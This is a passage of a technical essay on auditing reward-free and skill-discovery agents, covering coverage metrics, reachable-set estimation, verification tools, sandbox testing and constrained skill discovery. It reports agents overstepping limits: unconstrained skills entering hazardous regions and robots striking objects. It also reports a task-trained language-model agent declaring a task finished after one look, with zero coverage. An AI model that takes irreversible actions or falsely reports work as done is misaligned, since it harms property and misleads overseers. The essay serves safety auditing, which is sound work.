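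A two-dimensional picture of the state space is easier to read but riskier. In *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kusari (2020) collects the states from a batch of training episodes and compresses them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. He then lays a grid over the result and reports the share of occupied cells. On a pole-balancing task, choosing the starting states more carefully raised this share by 19.5% over 1,000 episodes, averaged across 50 runs. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage" and doesn't equate it with actual coverage.

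That caution is justified because Kusari sets the edges of the grid from the states the agent has visited, so a region far outside them doesn't count as a gap. He also runs t-SNE again for each batch and adds the occupied cells to those from earlier batches. t-SNE has no fixed map from states to positions, so the same cell can stand for different states in different batches.

Compression can also place a hazardous state very close to a safe one. Suppose a robot has 42 independent variables, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Two random states are typically about 9 units apart. But if a state differs from an ordinary one only in motor temperature, by 3 standard deviations, the two are 3 units apart. t-SNE will probably place them side by side, in a cell that already counts as occupied.

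The auditor can fix this in practice by giving every listed hazard its own entry, computed from the raw variables, whatever cells are used for the rest. It also helps to add entries for situations just before a hazard, such as moving towards the stairs from within a metre. If a hazard is an event, its entry has to use the history of the rollout.

### Guarantees from reward-free exploration

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study an algorithm that explores a finite environment without a reward. They prove that, after enough rollouts, its data are sufficient to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function supplied afterwards.

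The guarantee covers "significant" states, meaning those that at least one policy reaches at the given step with probability δ or more. The algorithm may ignore the rest because they can't affect the total reward much. Suppose there are 100 states, rollouts last 50 steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Ignoring one such state at one step reduces the total reward by at most 50δ. Over all states and steps, the reduction is at most 100 × 50 × 50δ. Setting δ to 4 in a million limits this reduction to at most 1, out of a possible total reward of 50.

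For a single robot, a hazard below that threshold may not be a concern, because any policy enters it with a probability of at most 50 × 0.000004, or 0.02%, per rollout. But a fleet that makes a million rollouts could enter it about 200 times in the worst case, even though the exploration data may contain no examples of it.

Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, treat coverage as a list of requirements. For every state, action and step, somebody specifies a minimum number of visits c. Any algorithm that meets the requirements with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the allowed chance of failure) needs an expected number of rollouts of at least

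$$(1-\delta)\,\inf_{\rho}\,\max_{s,a,h}\,\frac{c_h(s,a)}{\rho_h(s,a)}$$

where ρ is the visit distribution of a possible policy, and the maximum runs over the combinations with a requirement. If the auditor wants 100 visits to a place that the best policy enters in one rollout out of 1,000, the audit needs around 100,000 rollouts even when the auditor knows exactly how the environment works. One way to reduce the cost is to require fewer visits to places that are hard to reach. With a base requirement of 1,000, a place that no policy enters with probability above 1% would need only 10. That is sensible for estimating average reward, but an auditor may want the full number for a rare and serious hazard.

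Al-Marjani and colleagues assume that for every state and every step after the first, some policy can reach that state at that step. This fails in the 16-cell room, because an agent can't get from one corner to the opposite corner in one step. The auditor would have to leave unreachable combinations of state and step off the list, which requires knowing which ones they are.

These guarantees apply to specific exploration algorithms in finite environments, so training a neural network to maximise entropy or learn diverse skills doesn't provide them. But the auditor can run one of these algorithms in a small simulator, define a reward that is 1 for entering the hazard set and 0 otherwise, and use the data to compute a near-optimal policy for that reward. That policy's hazard rate would be close to the highest rate any policy could achieve in that simulator.

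### Estimating what the audit has not seen

The auditor usually has a log of the agent's rollouts and wants to know how much is missing from it. The Good-Turing rule estimates this from the number of cells that appear in exactly one rollout. Suppose the auditor records 1,000 independent rollouts and finds 12 such cells. The expected number of new cells in the next rollout is then about 12/1,000 = 0.012.

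To see why, hold out each of the 1,000 rollouts in turn and count the cells that appear in it but in none of the other 999. Each of the 12 cells gets counted once, so the average held-out rollout contains 0.012 cells that are new relative to the rest. In symbols, if a rollout enters cell c with probability q_c and f₁ is the number of cells that appear in exactly one of n rollouts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)^{n-1}$$

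The right-hand side is the expected number of new cells in a rollout after n − 1 others. The expected number after n others is slightly lower.

The chance that the next rollout contains anything new can be lower than 1.2%, because new cells may come in groups. If all 12 cells come from three unusual rollouts, only 0.3% of rollouts contained a unique cell. The auditor should report that percentage too, and watch those three rollouts.

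The rule assumes that the rollouts are independent draws from the same process, with the same policy and environment, and the same method of choosing z and the starting state. For a skill policy, this means drawing a new z and a new starting state for each rollout. The calculation excludes rollouts from a directed search for hazards. It counts rollouts rather than time steps, because a cell that the agent enters once and occupies for 50 steps would otherwise look common. If users will choose z deliberately in deployment, the estimate applies only to the auditor's random choices.

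A count of 12 is also quite uncertain. If the unique cells turned up independently, a 95% interval would run from about 6 to 21, or 0.006 to 0.021 new cells per rollout, and grouping makes the true interval wider. The rate falls with more rollouts, so the next 1,000 should add at most about 12 new cells on average. The rule does not predict which cells those will be. Even if the estimate for new cells is tiny, a hazard that occurs in one rollout out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 rollouts.

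The rule grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing, to estimate how likely the next random input is to make a program do something new. Because the rule is borrowed from software testing, an auditor should check it before using it on an agent's rollouts. One check is to compute the estimate from the first 500 rollouts and compare it with the number of new cells in the next 500. If the first half has 15 cells that only one rollout visited, but the second half adds 60 new cells, the rollouts are probably not draws from the same process.

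If the cells are so small that every rollout enters one that no earlier rollout visited, the estimate will always be high and the auditor will learn little from it.

### Coverage for language-model agents

An agent that acts through text has no obvious grid. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use a list of checkpoints instead. Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of M checkpoints that the agent reaches or observes:

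$$\text{ECC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i\in\tau]$$

where τ is the record of one exploration session, and the indicator is 1 if checkpoint cᵢ appears in it. The checkpoints come from the internal data of the simulated environment. They are places the agent can go, objects it can interact with, and actions that work on those objects, such as opening a drawer. A program matches them against the text of the session, so no language model has to judge the result.

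Ye and colleagues told several models to explore three text environments for up to 100 steps, without giving them a task. ALFWorld simulates a household, ScienceWorld simulates science experiments, and TextCraft involves gathering materials and crafting items.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% |
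| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the current frontier. The effect of task training is more relevant. Reinforcement learning on tasks lowered coverage for both Qwen models in all three environments, and the task-trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after about 7 to 12 steps on average. In one example, a task-trained model looked around a bedroom once, declared that it had finished, and had zero coverage. A model trained on both tasks and exploration used 49 steps in the same bedroom and reached 87%.

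An auditor could easily mistake the first of those sessions for good behaviour, since an agent that stops after one step won't enter a hazard. Counting steps doesn't solve the problem. In ScienceWorld, LLaMA3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both took about 98 steps, but LLaMA's coverage was 33.7% and Claude's was 89.3%.

Ye and colleagues also trained agents with checkpoint coverage as the only reward, which is a reward-free control objective in the sense used here. Checkpoint coverage is limited as a measure because it gives the same credit for finding a way to open a drawer as for finding a way to delete a file. The exploration prompt includes instructions to try all available actions and track which are irreversible, and the surest way to find out whether an action is irreversible is to take it. The researchers recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight in practical deployments.

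An auditor using this measure should add checkpoints for hazards and keep their results separate from the total. The original procedure ends by filtering checkpoints for relevance, which could remove an object that no task uses but that an exploring agent might damage. A complete list of checkpoints is also much easier to get from a simulator than from a real website or company network, where a score of 90% covers only the checkpoints someone thought to list.

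### Coverage in training and coverage in the audit

A developer may report coverage from training logs, which show the states the agent visited while learning. An auditor measures coverage on fresh rollouts of the finished agent, so the result includes only states the auditor has observed. The two results can differ greatly because training logs include early versions of the policy, which may have visited states that the final version avoids. For example, SEE's final skills may not be able to send the ball to every square it reached during training.

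If both logs use the same cells, the auditor can compare them cell by cell.

| | Seen in the audit | Not seen in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | The auditor has watched the agent in a situation it has practised | The agent may have learned to go there or to avoid it, so a directed test is worthwhile |
| Not seen in training | The agent is extrapolating, and its behaviour may vary a lot between nearby states | Neither the agent nor the auditor has any experience of it |

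Hazards that appear only in the training log deserve particular attention because a reward-free agent has no task penalty to discourage it from returning to them, and a skill or test reward might bring the behaviour back. The auditor can restart the simulator from states recorded just before the hazard and see what the finished agent does. For cells seen only in the audit, the auditor should repeat the run with small changes to the starting state, since one rollout without a hazard from an unfamiliar state is weak evidence about nearby states.

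Cells missing from both logs are harder to handle. Some may be impossible to enter, and others may be a few steps from places the agent visits every day. Both kinds have counts of zero, so telling them apart requires a model of how the agent can move.

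## Estimating which states the agent could reach

An agent may be able to reach a hazard even if no visits to it were recorded. To check, the auditor has to estimate the agent's reachable set, meaning the states it could enter given a specified time limit, starting states and behaviours. For an agent with many skills, the reachable set depends heavily on which behaviours the auditor includes.

### Three reachable sets on one map

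Suppose a robot works in the 4 × 4 room from earlier, which now has a locked two-cell store beyond its north-east corner. The hazard is in the store. On the map, A is the robot's starting cell, K is the key, S is the store and the vertical line is the door.

```
.  .  .  .  |  S  S
.  .  .  .
.  A  .  .
K  .  .  .
```

The robot picks up the key by entering K and needs the key to pass through the door. Each of its four skills moves it one step at a time in one compass direction until a wall stops it. The developer ships the robot with the east skill switched on, and the auditor allows 10 steps.

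| Reachable set | Behaviours included | Cells reached | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The east skill | 3 | Where does the agent go if nobody changes its settings? |
| Skill | Any one skill, held for the whole run | 7 | Where can a user send it by choosing z? |
| Action | Any sequence of available actions | 18 | Where could it go under some other policy or controller? |

Of the three sets, only the action-reachable set contains the store. The robot needs nine steps to get there: two to fetch the key, six to cross to the opposite corner and one to go through the door. If the auditor had allowed only eight steps, the store would have been outside all three sets. That would be the strongest kind of result, since it would hold for every policy, including any trained later. But it would depend on the map being right, and it would fail if staff left the door open.

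The starting state includes whether the robot has the key, as well as the robot's position. If the robot still has the key from an earlier run and starts in the top row, the east skill alone takes it into the store.

The sets are nested because the default behaviour is one of the skills and each skill is a sequence of actions. If a control-seeking policy runs first, as in SEE, the auditor should include the states it visits in the skill-reachable set and start the skills from the states where it ends.

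Running the robot with random actions is a poor way to estimate the action-reachable set. Only 40 of the 5⁹ possible nine-action sequences take the robot into the store, or about 1 in 49,000. An auditor who ran 3,000 random sequences would have a 6% chance of finding one, although a planner with the map could get the robot into the store every time.

### States reachable within L expected steps

The number of steps a robot needs to reach a state varies from run to run when its wheels slip. Research on autonomous exploration, in which an agent learns to reach many states without a task reward, therefore uses the average number of steps. Let v(s₀ → s) be the expected number of steps a policy takes to first enter state s from the start s₀. A state s is L-controllable if v(s₀ → s) ≤ L for some policy.

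Lim and Auer showed in 2012 that finding all such states can take exponentially many exploration steps. According to *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020), this is because the best route to a state may pass through states that are not L-controllable. Suppose one action drops the robot at random into one of 1,000 side rooms, and each has a different unmarked exit into the same vault. A policy that took the right exit from every room would reach the vault in two steps. But to learn the exits, the robot would have to visit all the side rooms, and landing in any particular one takes 1,000 tries on average.

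Lim and Auer solved this by counting only incrementally L-controllable states. The starting state qualifies automatically. Another state qualifies if a policy can reach it in L steps or fewer on average while traveling only through states that already qualify. With L = 100, none of the side rooms qualifies, so the vault doesn't either. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023) notes that the resulting set is finite even when the environment is infinite, which makes it a realistic target for a learner. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) gives each action its own cost, so an auditor could measure L in seconds or battery charge instead of steps.

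This definition identifies the states an agent could learn to reach reliably by exploring outwards from its start. It helps predict which abilities a reward-free agent might acquire, but an auditor shouldn't treat the remaining states as safe. A robot could reach the vault in two steps if someone programmed in the exits, or by luck if it pressed buttons at random.

Using the average can also hide a substantial risk. Suppose each step on the locked-store map has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the robot where it was. Entering the store now takes 9/0.8 = 11.25 steps on average, so the store doesn't count as reachable when L = 10. Yet a robot heading for the store has a 38% chance of entering within 10 steps, since it needs at least nine of ten attempts to succeed.

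The learned routes can also be slow. The standard target only requires the learner to reach each state within L(1 + ε) steps, where ε is a small tolerance. With L = 100 and ε = 0.1, a learner could meet the target with a 110-step route to a hazard two steps from the start. The auditor therefore can't use the lengths of these routes to estimate how much warning a human operator would get.

### Propagating a set of starting states

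Formal verification can cover infinitely many starting states at once. For an agent with a neural policy, it works roughly like this:

1. Describe the starting states as a region, such as a box with a range for every variable.
2. Compute a region that contains every action the network could choose from there.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every possible state at the next control step.
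4. Repeat until the time limit, and check whether any of the regions overlaps the hazard set.

If none of the reachable regions computed from a set of starting states overlaps the hazard, the auditor has proved that the agent can't enter the hazard from those states, as long as the equations used are right. An overlap is harder to interpret because the computed regions are usually larger than the true ones.

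The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller halves it at each step by adding −x/2. The true range after one step is 0 to 0.5. A careless calculation treats the state and the action as independent, so it adds their ranges (0 to 1 and −0.5 to 0) and gets −0.5 to 1. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.001 wide and the computed one is 58 wide. Practical tools keep track of how each action depends on the state, which takes more computing time.

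An annual friendly competition shows what the tools can handle. In 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers. None of the systems has more than 12 state variables. One of the tools, CORA, produced these results:

| System | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Proof in 33 s |
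| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proof in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proof in 2.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proof in 227 s, from a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No answer after 95 s |

Factors besides the number of variables can make reachable states hard to estimate. In the docking test, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed region grew enormously over the 40 seconds. For the pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers cut each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. The two navigation controllers have networks of the same size, but one was much easier to verify because it was trained on whole regions of states instead of single points.

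Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. A year earlier, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 systems, and CORA reached the same verdict on each instance as it did a year later. CORA proved 14 of the 23 instances (counting the reduced pole test), found violations in seven and left two undecided.

Tools that check only the network do better. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances of a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark. This kind of check can prove, for example, that a network never commands full speed when its sensors report an obstacle within a metre. But it covers only one pass through the network, so it doesn't show where the agent could be 100 steps later.

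To verify a skill policy, an auditor can treat z as extra state variables that never change. If the starting region includes every permitted z, the result covers the whole skill-reachable set. This adds only two variables for a METRA ant, but 64 for a CIC policy. The ant described earlier already has 42 state variables, so verifying its full body is well beyond these benchmarks. The method also comes from work on other kinds of controllers, since those in the benchmarks were trained by imitation or on specific tasks. A more practical option is to verify a simplified model, such as one of the robot's position and speed on the floor, and test separately how well the real robot matches it.

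### Bounding every sequence of actions

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability drops the trained policy and considers every control the agent's body allows. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the hazard set, with zero or negative values inside it. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, compute

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\;\min_{0\le t\le T}\;l\big(\xi_x^{u}(t)\big)$$

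where ξ(t) is the state at time t after starting at x and applying the controls u. V is the closest the agent comes to the hazard if it does everything possible to stay away. If V is zero or negative, failure is inevitable. A robot that is moving too fast to stop before the stairs is in such a state, so an auditor should count its entry into that state as a failure even if the recording ends before the fall.

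To test whether a hazard is in the action-reachable set, the auditor replaces the maximum over controls with a minimum. V then measures how close the agent could get if it tried to enter the hazard. A positive value means no sequence of controls would bring the agent into the hazard within the time allowed.

The standard way to solve for V uses a grid over the whole state space, which becomes impractical above six variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need 10¹² grid points. Feng and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate V and tested the method on systems with 2, 7, 13 and 40 variables. Because the approximation can be wrong, they corrected it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a probabilistic assurance instead of a proof.

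### Fitting a set to rollouts

Statistical methods need only recorded rollouts, so they work when nobody can write down the agent's equations of motion. They estimate a region that should contain most future rollouts, usually with a claim such as "with 95% confidence, at least 95% of new rollouts stay inside." The first 95% allows for the chance that the recorded rollouts were unrepresentative.

An auditor can use three common methods to find a circle around the charging point that contains at least 95% of the robot's future rollouts.

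- *Scenario optimisation* draws the smallest circle that contains all the recorded rollouts. Since only the radius is adjustable, 59 rollouts are enough for 95% confidence. A more flexible shape needs more data. By the formula in Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, a box with four adjustable sides needs 153 rollouts, and a box with an upper and lower limit on each of 42 variables needs about 2,000.
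- *The held-out method* lets the auditor choose the circle in any way at all, including by guessing, and then tests it on fresh rollouts. If 59 fresh rollouts all stay inside, the auditor can make the same claim.
- *Conformal prediction* ranks the rollouts by how far each one strayed and uses one of the largest distances as the radius.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic rule for choosing that distance. For 100 rollouts and 95% coverage, the rule picks the fifth largest distance. The resulting circle covers 95% of future rollouts on average over many repetitions of the procedure, but in about 44% of repetitions it covers less than 95%. An auditor has only one circle and needs to be confident that it covers at least 95%, which means using the second largest distance instead.

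Dietrich and colleagues show that all three methods assume independent rollouts from the same distribution. They find that if the auditor already has a region and only wants to know how often rollouts leave it, the held-out method gives a tighter bound than conformal prediction, which requires the error rate to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

If a region contains 95% of rollouts and the hazard lies outside it, the auditor has shown only that at most 5% of rollouts reach the hazard, which would be far too many for most serious hazards. These methods are more useful for estimating how far an agent normally strays than for certifying that it rarely reaches a hazard.

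### Changing the controller after calibration

All these guarantees apply to the conditions under which the rollouts were recorded. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of changing the starting states and the controller. Its method, CDDR, fits a linear model to recorded movements, then computes every state the model could reach from the permitted starting states with any permitted inputs. Finally, it enlarges this set to allow for the model's prediction errors, using conformal prediction to choose the margin.

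The main test used a simulated linear system with five variables over five steps, or a quarter of a second. The researchers used 100 rollouts to fit the model and 100 to choose the margin. The method guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of new rollouts under the same conditions would stay inside the regions at every step. Two comparison methods applied conformal prediction directly to the observed states, one with a model and one without. The table gives the percentage of test rollouts that stayed inside.

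| Test conditions | CDDR | Direct, with a model | Direct, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starting states at the corners of the permitted range | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Different controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The direct methods learned where rollouts usually went under the original conditions, so they estimated something like a default reachable set. CDDR allowed for every permitted input, which is closer to an action-reachable set. Its final region was about six times as large by volume as theirs.

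CDDR's good results in the last three rows are experimental findings. The 95% guarantee covers only the first row, unless the user adds a margin for the error in the fitted model, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating that error from data to future work. They also tested a nonlinear system with two variables, where 99.96% of rollouts stayed inside. That system had no controller, so the test doesn't show whether CDDR withstands a change of controller when the dynamics are nonlinear. A walking robot would be a much harder case because it makes and breaks contact with the ground.

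Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine statistics with set propagation in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a neural network to predict an unknown system's next state, bound the network's errors with conformal prediction, and propagate those bounds through the policy. They tested this in seven settings, including drones and lane following, and added a separate bound for the unknown distribution of starting states. But they also trained the policies to be easier to verify, so an auditor, who has to accept the policy as delivered, may get much looser bounds.

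A policy that acts on camera images raises a further problem, because formal tools would need a model of every image the camera could produce. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* by bounding the error in the vision network's position estimates. They use different bounds for different regions of the state space, since a camera may be less accurate at high speed, for example. They then propagate the bounds through known equations of motion. This method requires a system that estimates its position and then acts on that estimate, so it doesn't directly suit a policy that goes straight from pixels to actions.

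### No hazard in 3,000 rollouts

For a specific hazard, the auditor can skip the region and count entries. Suppose 3,000 independent rollouts contain none. The calculation used earlier to decide how many skills to sample also works in reverse, giving the 95% upper limit on the probability p that a rollout enters the hazard:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

If an agent never enters a given state in 3,000 rollouts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of entry is about 0.1% per rollout. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such audits would record no entries. For other large numbers of rollouts with no entries, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rollouts. One entry in 3,000 rollouts would raise the limit to 0.16%.

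This is the held-out method with no failures. From the same data, conformal prediction would give only 0.37% when adjusted so that the auditor can look at the results before choosing the error rate.

The auditor should choose the number of rollouts in advance and count every one. If a rollout enters the hazard and the developer fixes the agent, the count has to start again. If there are several hazards, the auditor can count entry into any of them as one event, and the 0.1% limit then applies to all of them together.

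In a fleet that makes a million runs, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 entries.

The probability p is an average over the starting states, skills and environments that the auditor sampled. Suppose the robot started near the stairs in 2% of the test rollouts but will do so in 30% of real ones. Starts near the stairs will then be 15 times as common as in the audit, so the limit rises to 1.5%, even if nothing else changes. If the robot never started near the stairs in the audit, the rollouts give no limit for that situation.

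If the auditor made 100 rollouts in each of 30 floor plans, the 3,000 rollouts are not independent evidence about floor plans. If each plan either always leads the robot into the hazard or never does, the auditor has effectively tested 30 cases, and the upper limit on the share of dangerous plans is 9.5%.

### When a user or controller picks the skill

The bound is weakest when someone chooses the skill deliberately. If the audit drew skill z with probability p(z), and that skill enters the hazard with probability h(z), then p is the sum of p(z)·h(z) over all the skills. No single term can exceed the total, so

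$$h(z)\le\frac{p}{p(z)}$$

For equally likely skills, a limit of 0.1% on p implies:

| Number of skills | Upper limit for the worst skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 or more | No useful limit |

Suppose there are 2,000 skills, one of which always enters the hazard. Then p is 0.05%, so the 0.1% limit is correct, but 3,000 random rollouts have a 22% chance of never sampling that skill. If z is continuous, the probability of sampling any particular value is zero, so the clean rollouts don't limit what the agent could do when given that value.

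If there are only a few skills, the auditor can test each one separately. To show with 95% confidence that 10 skills all have hazard rates below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 clean rollouts per skill, or about 30,000 in total. Testing every skill isn't feasible when the skill space is large or continuous, so it makes more sense to search for a hazardous skill.

A higher-level controller that switches skills during a run causes a different problem. On the locked-store map, none of the four skills enters the store when run alone from cell A, so the true hazard rate for single-skill rollouts from that cell is zero. But a controller that uses west, south, north and east in turn can fetch the key and enter the store in nine steps. Testing the skills separately does not bound the controller's hazard rate, because switching puts the robot in states from which the auditor never started a skill.

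If the controller is finished, the auditor can include it in the test and run 3,000 fresh rollouts of the complete system. If the controller will keep learning after deployment, those rollouts cover only the version the auditor tested. The auditor then needs either a bound on the action-reachable set or a physical barrier that no sequence of actions can open. In this example, that barrier would require keeping the key out of the room.

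## Testing for harmful behaviour in a sandbox

An auditor shouldn't rely on a barrier until somebody has let the agent try to get past it. This test should take place in a sandbox, which is a simulator or isolated system where entering a hazard does little damage. A sandbox also allows tests that nobody would permit at the real site, such as starting the robot at the top of the stairs a thousand times.

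### Building the test

An auditor would normally begin by testing a robot in a physics simulator, or a software agent in a copy of the system with no connection to the original. Either way, the sandbox has to model the hazards, because tests can't show a robot breaking glass if the simulated glass never breaks.

A program should be able to detect each hazard without human help. Suitable hazards include a marked area of floor, a contact force above a stated limit, and a drawer that should stay shut. As with the test rewards, the auditor places some hazards near the starting states and others behind obstacles, and pairs each with a harmless object at a similar distance as a control.

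The log should include every entry into the hazard set, with the starting state, the skill input z, the time of entry and the length of stay. For runs with no entry, it should give the closest approach. It should also show how far the agent explored. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) tested a goal-seeking ground robot in eight environments, with random starting positions inside a safe region. The researchers recorded safety violations and the number of states the robot explored before it reached the goal or broke the safety limit.

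A limit on average cost is a poor test of whether an agent avoids serious hazards. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots and hazards, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. If each step in a hazard costs 1, an agent could spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard and still meet the limit.

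The auditor then widens the agent's access in stages and writes a stopping rule for each stage before it begins. For the household robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent can affect | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator on a machine with no network connection | Simulated objects | The agent affects anything outside the simulator |
| Real robot in an empty fenced area, at low speed and force | Its own body and the fence | It pushes against the fence, or moves in ways the simulator didn't predict |
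| Same area, with replaceable objects | Those objects | It enters a hazard more often than in the simulator |
| Real site with nobody else there | Real property | It enters any hazard |

Access also includes the range of z, the length of a run and permission to switch skills during a run. If the auditor changes only one of these at a time, it's easier to tell what caused a problem. After the developer modifies the agent, testing should go back to the simulator.

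On hardware, the stopping rule should work without waiting for a person. *ENPIRE* (2026) trains real robots on tasks, and immediately ends a run and triggers an automatic reset when the robot leaves a permitted range of positions and movements. However, nobody then sees what the robot would have done next. In a simulator, the auditor can log the violation and let the run continue, which might reveal, for example, that a robot that knocks over a vase then drives through the broken glass.

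Starting tests at low speeds and with cheap objects also limits the damage from hazards that nobody listed. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs to control real robots. One robot turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, and another hit a camera with its elbow. The agent added rules against both kinds of accident only after they had happened.

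### What skill discovery learns without a constraint

Several papers report that unconstrained skill discovery produces unsafe behaviour. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used METRA, which rewards skills for moving far apart on a learned map, as its baseline. In a simulated environment where the left side was treated as hazardous and the right side as safe, METRA's skills spread over both. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, METRA learned to move mainly by rolling, which could damage a real machine.

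*COLLIE* attributes such results to uniform exploration, which sends the agent into hazardous regions along with useful ones. This explanation fits the experiment with two sides, since METRA's training included no signal that the left side was hazardous. The result shows only that the objective gave the agent no reason to avoid the hazard, not that the agent preferred it. Most of this evidence also comes from papers that introduce a remedy, and their authors had reason to choose settings where the unconstrained method does badly. Still, the evidence establishes that an auditor can't assume an agent trained without rewards will avoid a hazard by default.

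### DoDont and instruction videos

Kim and colleagues' remedy, DoDont, normally uses four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A classifier learns to tell them apart from pairs of consecutive frames. DoDont then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output:

$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

Here p̂ is close to 1 for a step that looks like the wanted videos and close to 0 for one that looks like the unwanted videos. The rest is METRA's usual reward for moving in the direction of z.

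The tests used a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot, with four random seeds. In the hazard test, DoDont's skills stayed on the safe side and covered it well. SMERL and DGPO, two methods that combine a diversity reward with a task reward, also stayed on the safe side but hardly moved. In another test, the videos showed running as wanted behaviour and rolling or flipping as unwanted behaviour, and DoDont learned to run without rolling or flipping.

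The hazard test measured "safe state coverage", which adds 1 for each safe state covered and subtracts 1 for each hazardous one. An agent that covers 30 safe states and 10 hazardous ones scores 20, the same as an agent that covers 20 safe states and no hazardous ones, so an auditor would need the two counts separately. The coverage figures also come from only 48 randomly drawn skills at each evaluation. Even if all 48 had avoided hazardous states, up to about 6% of the skill space could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence.

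Multiplying the reward has a weakness that this layout couldn't reveal. A step through a hazard earns almost nothing but isn't penalised, so if a narrow hazard lay between two safe areas, an agent could give up a few steps' reward to cross it and then collect the full reward on the other side. An auditor should therefore include a hazard that blocks a shortcut.

DoDont also requires existing examples of the behaviour. For the cheetah and the four-legged robot, the researchers made the videos of wanted behaviour by training expert agents on a task reward for over 2 million steps. Yang and colleagues tried labelling the frames with an image-and-text model instead of using expert demonstrations, but the resulting classifier was only about 70% accurate.

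When the hazard was a known area of floor, a simple hand-written rule did better than the videos. The rule multiplied METRA's reward by 1 on the safe side and 0 on the hazardous side. In the cheetah test, a hand-written reward that penalised flipping did worse than the videos, because running forwards sometimes triggered the penalty. Videos therefore seem most useful when people can recognise a hazard but have trouble writing a rule for it.

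### HaSD and human preferences

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask a person to compare two short pieces of behaviour and choose the better one. A model learns a reward from these choices. Their method, HaSD, adds it to the reward from LSD, an older relative of METRA that favours skills that travel far:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{human}}+r_{\text{LSD}}$$

A larger α gives more weight to the person's preferences and usually leads to less varied skills.

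The first test environment, Nav2D, was a circular room with four hazardous areas. The researchers sampled 2,000 skills from policies trained with five seeds. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while HaSD's skills went around the hazards and still covered most of the rest of the room. The researchers then trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing skills, without giving it the hazards' locations. They tested it on 1,000 goals, with nine seeds.

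| Skills from | Information about hazards in skill training | Goals reached | Mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | Preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | Preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL | Full reward function | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD reduced the cost by 44% compared with LSD and reached almost as many goals. But its cost of 6.7 was still far from zero, even though every start and goal was outside the hazards. The average also doesn't show whether the controller entered hazards briefly in most runs or stayed in them for a long time in a few.

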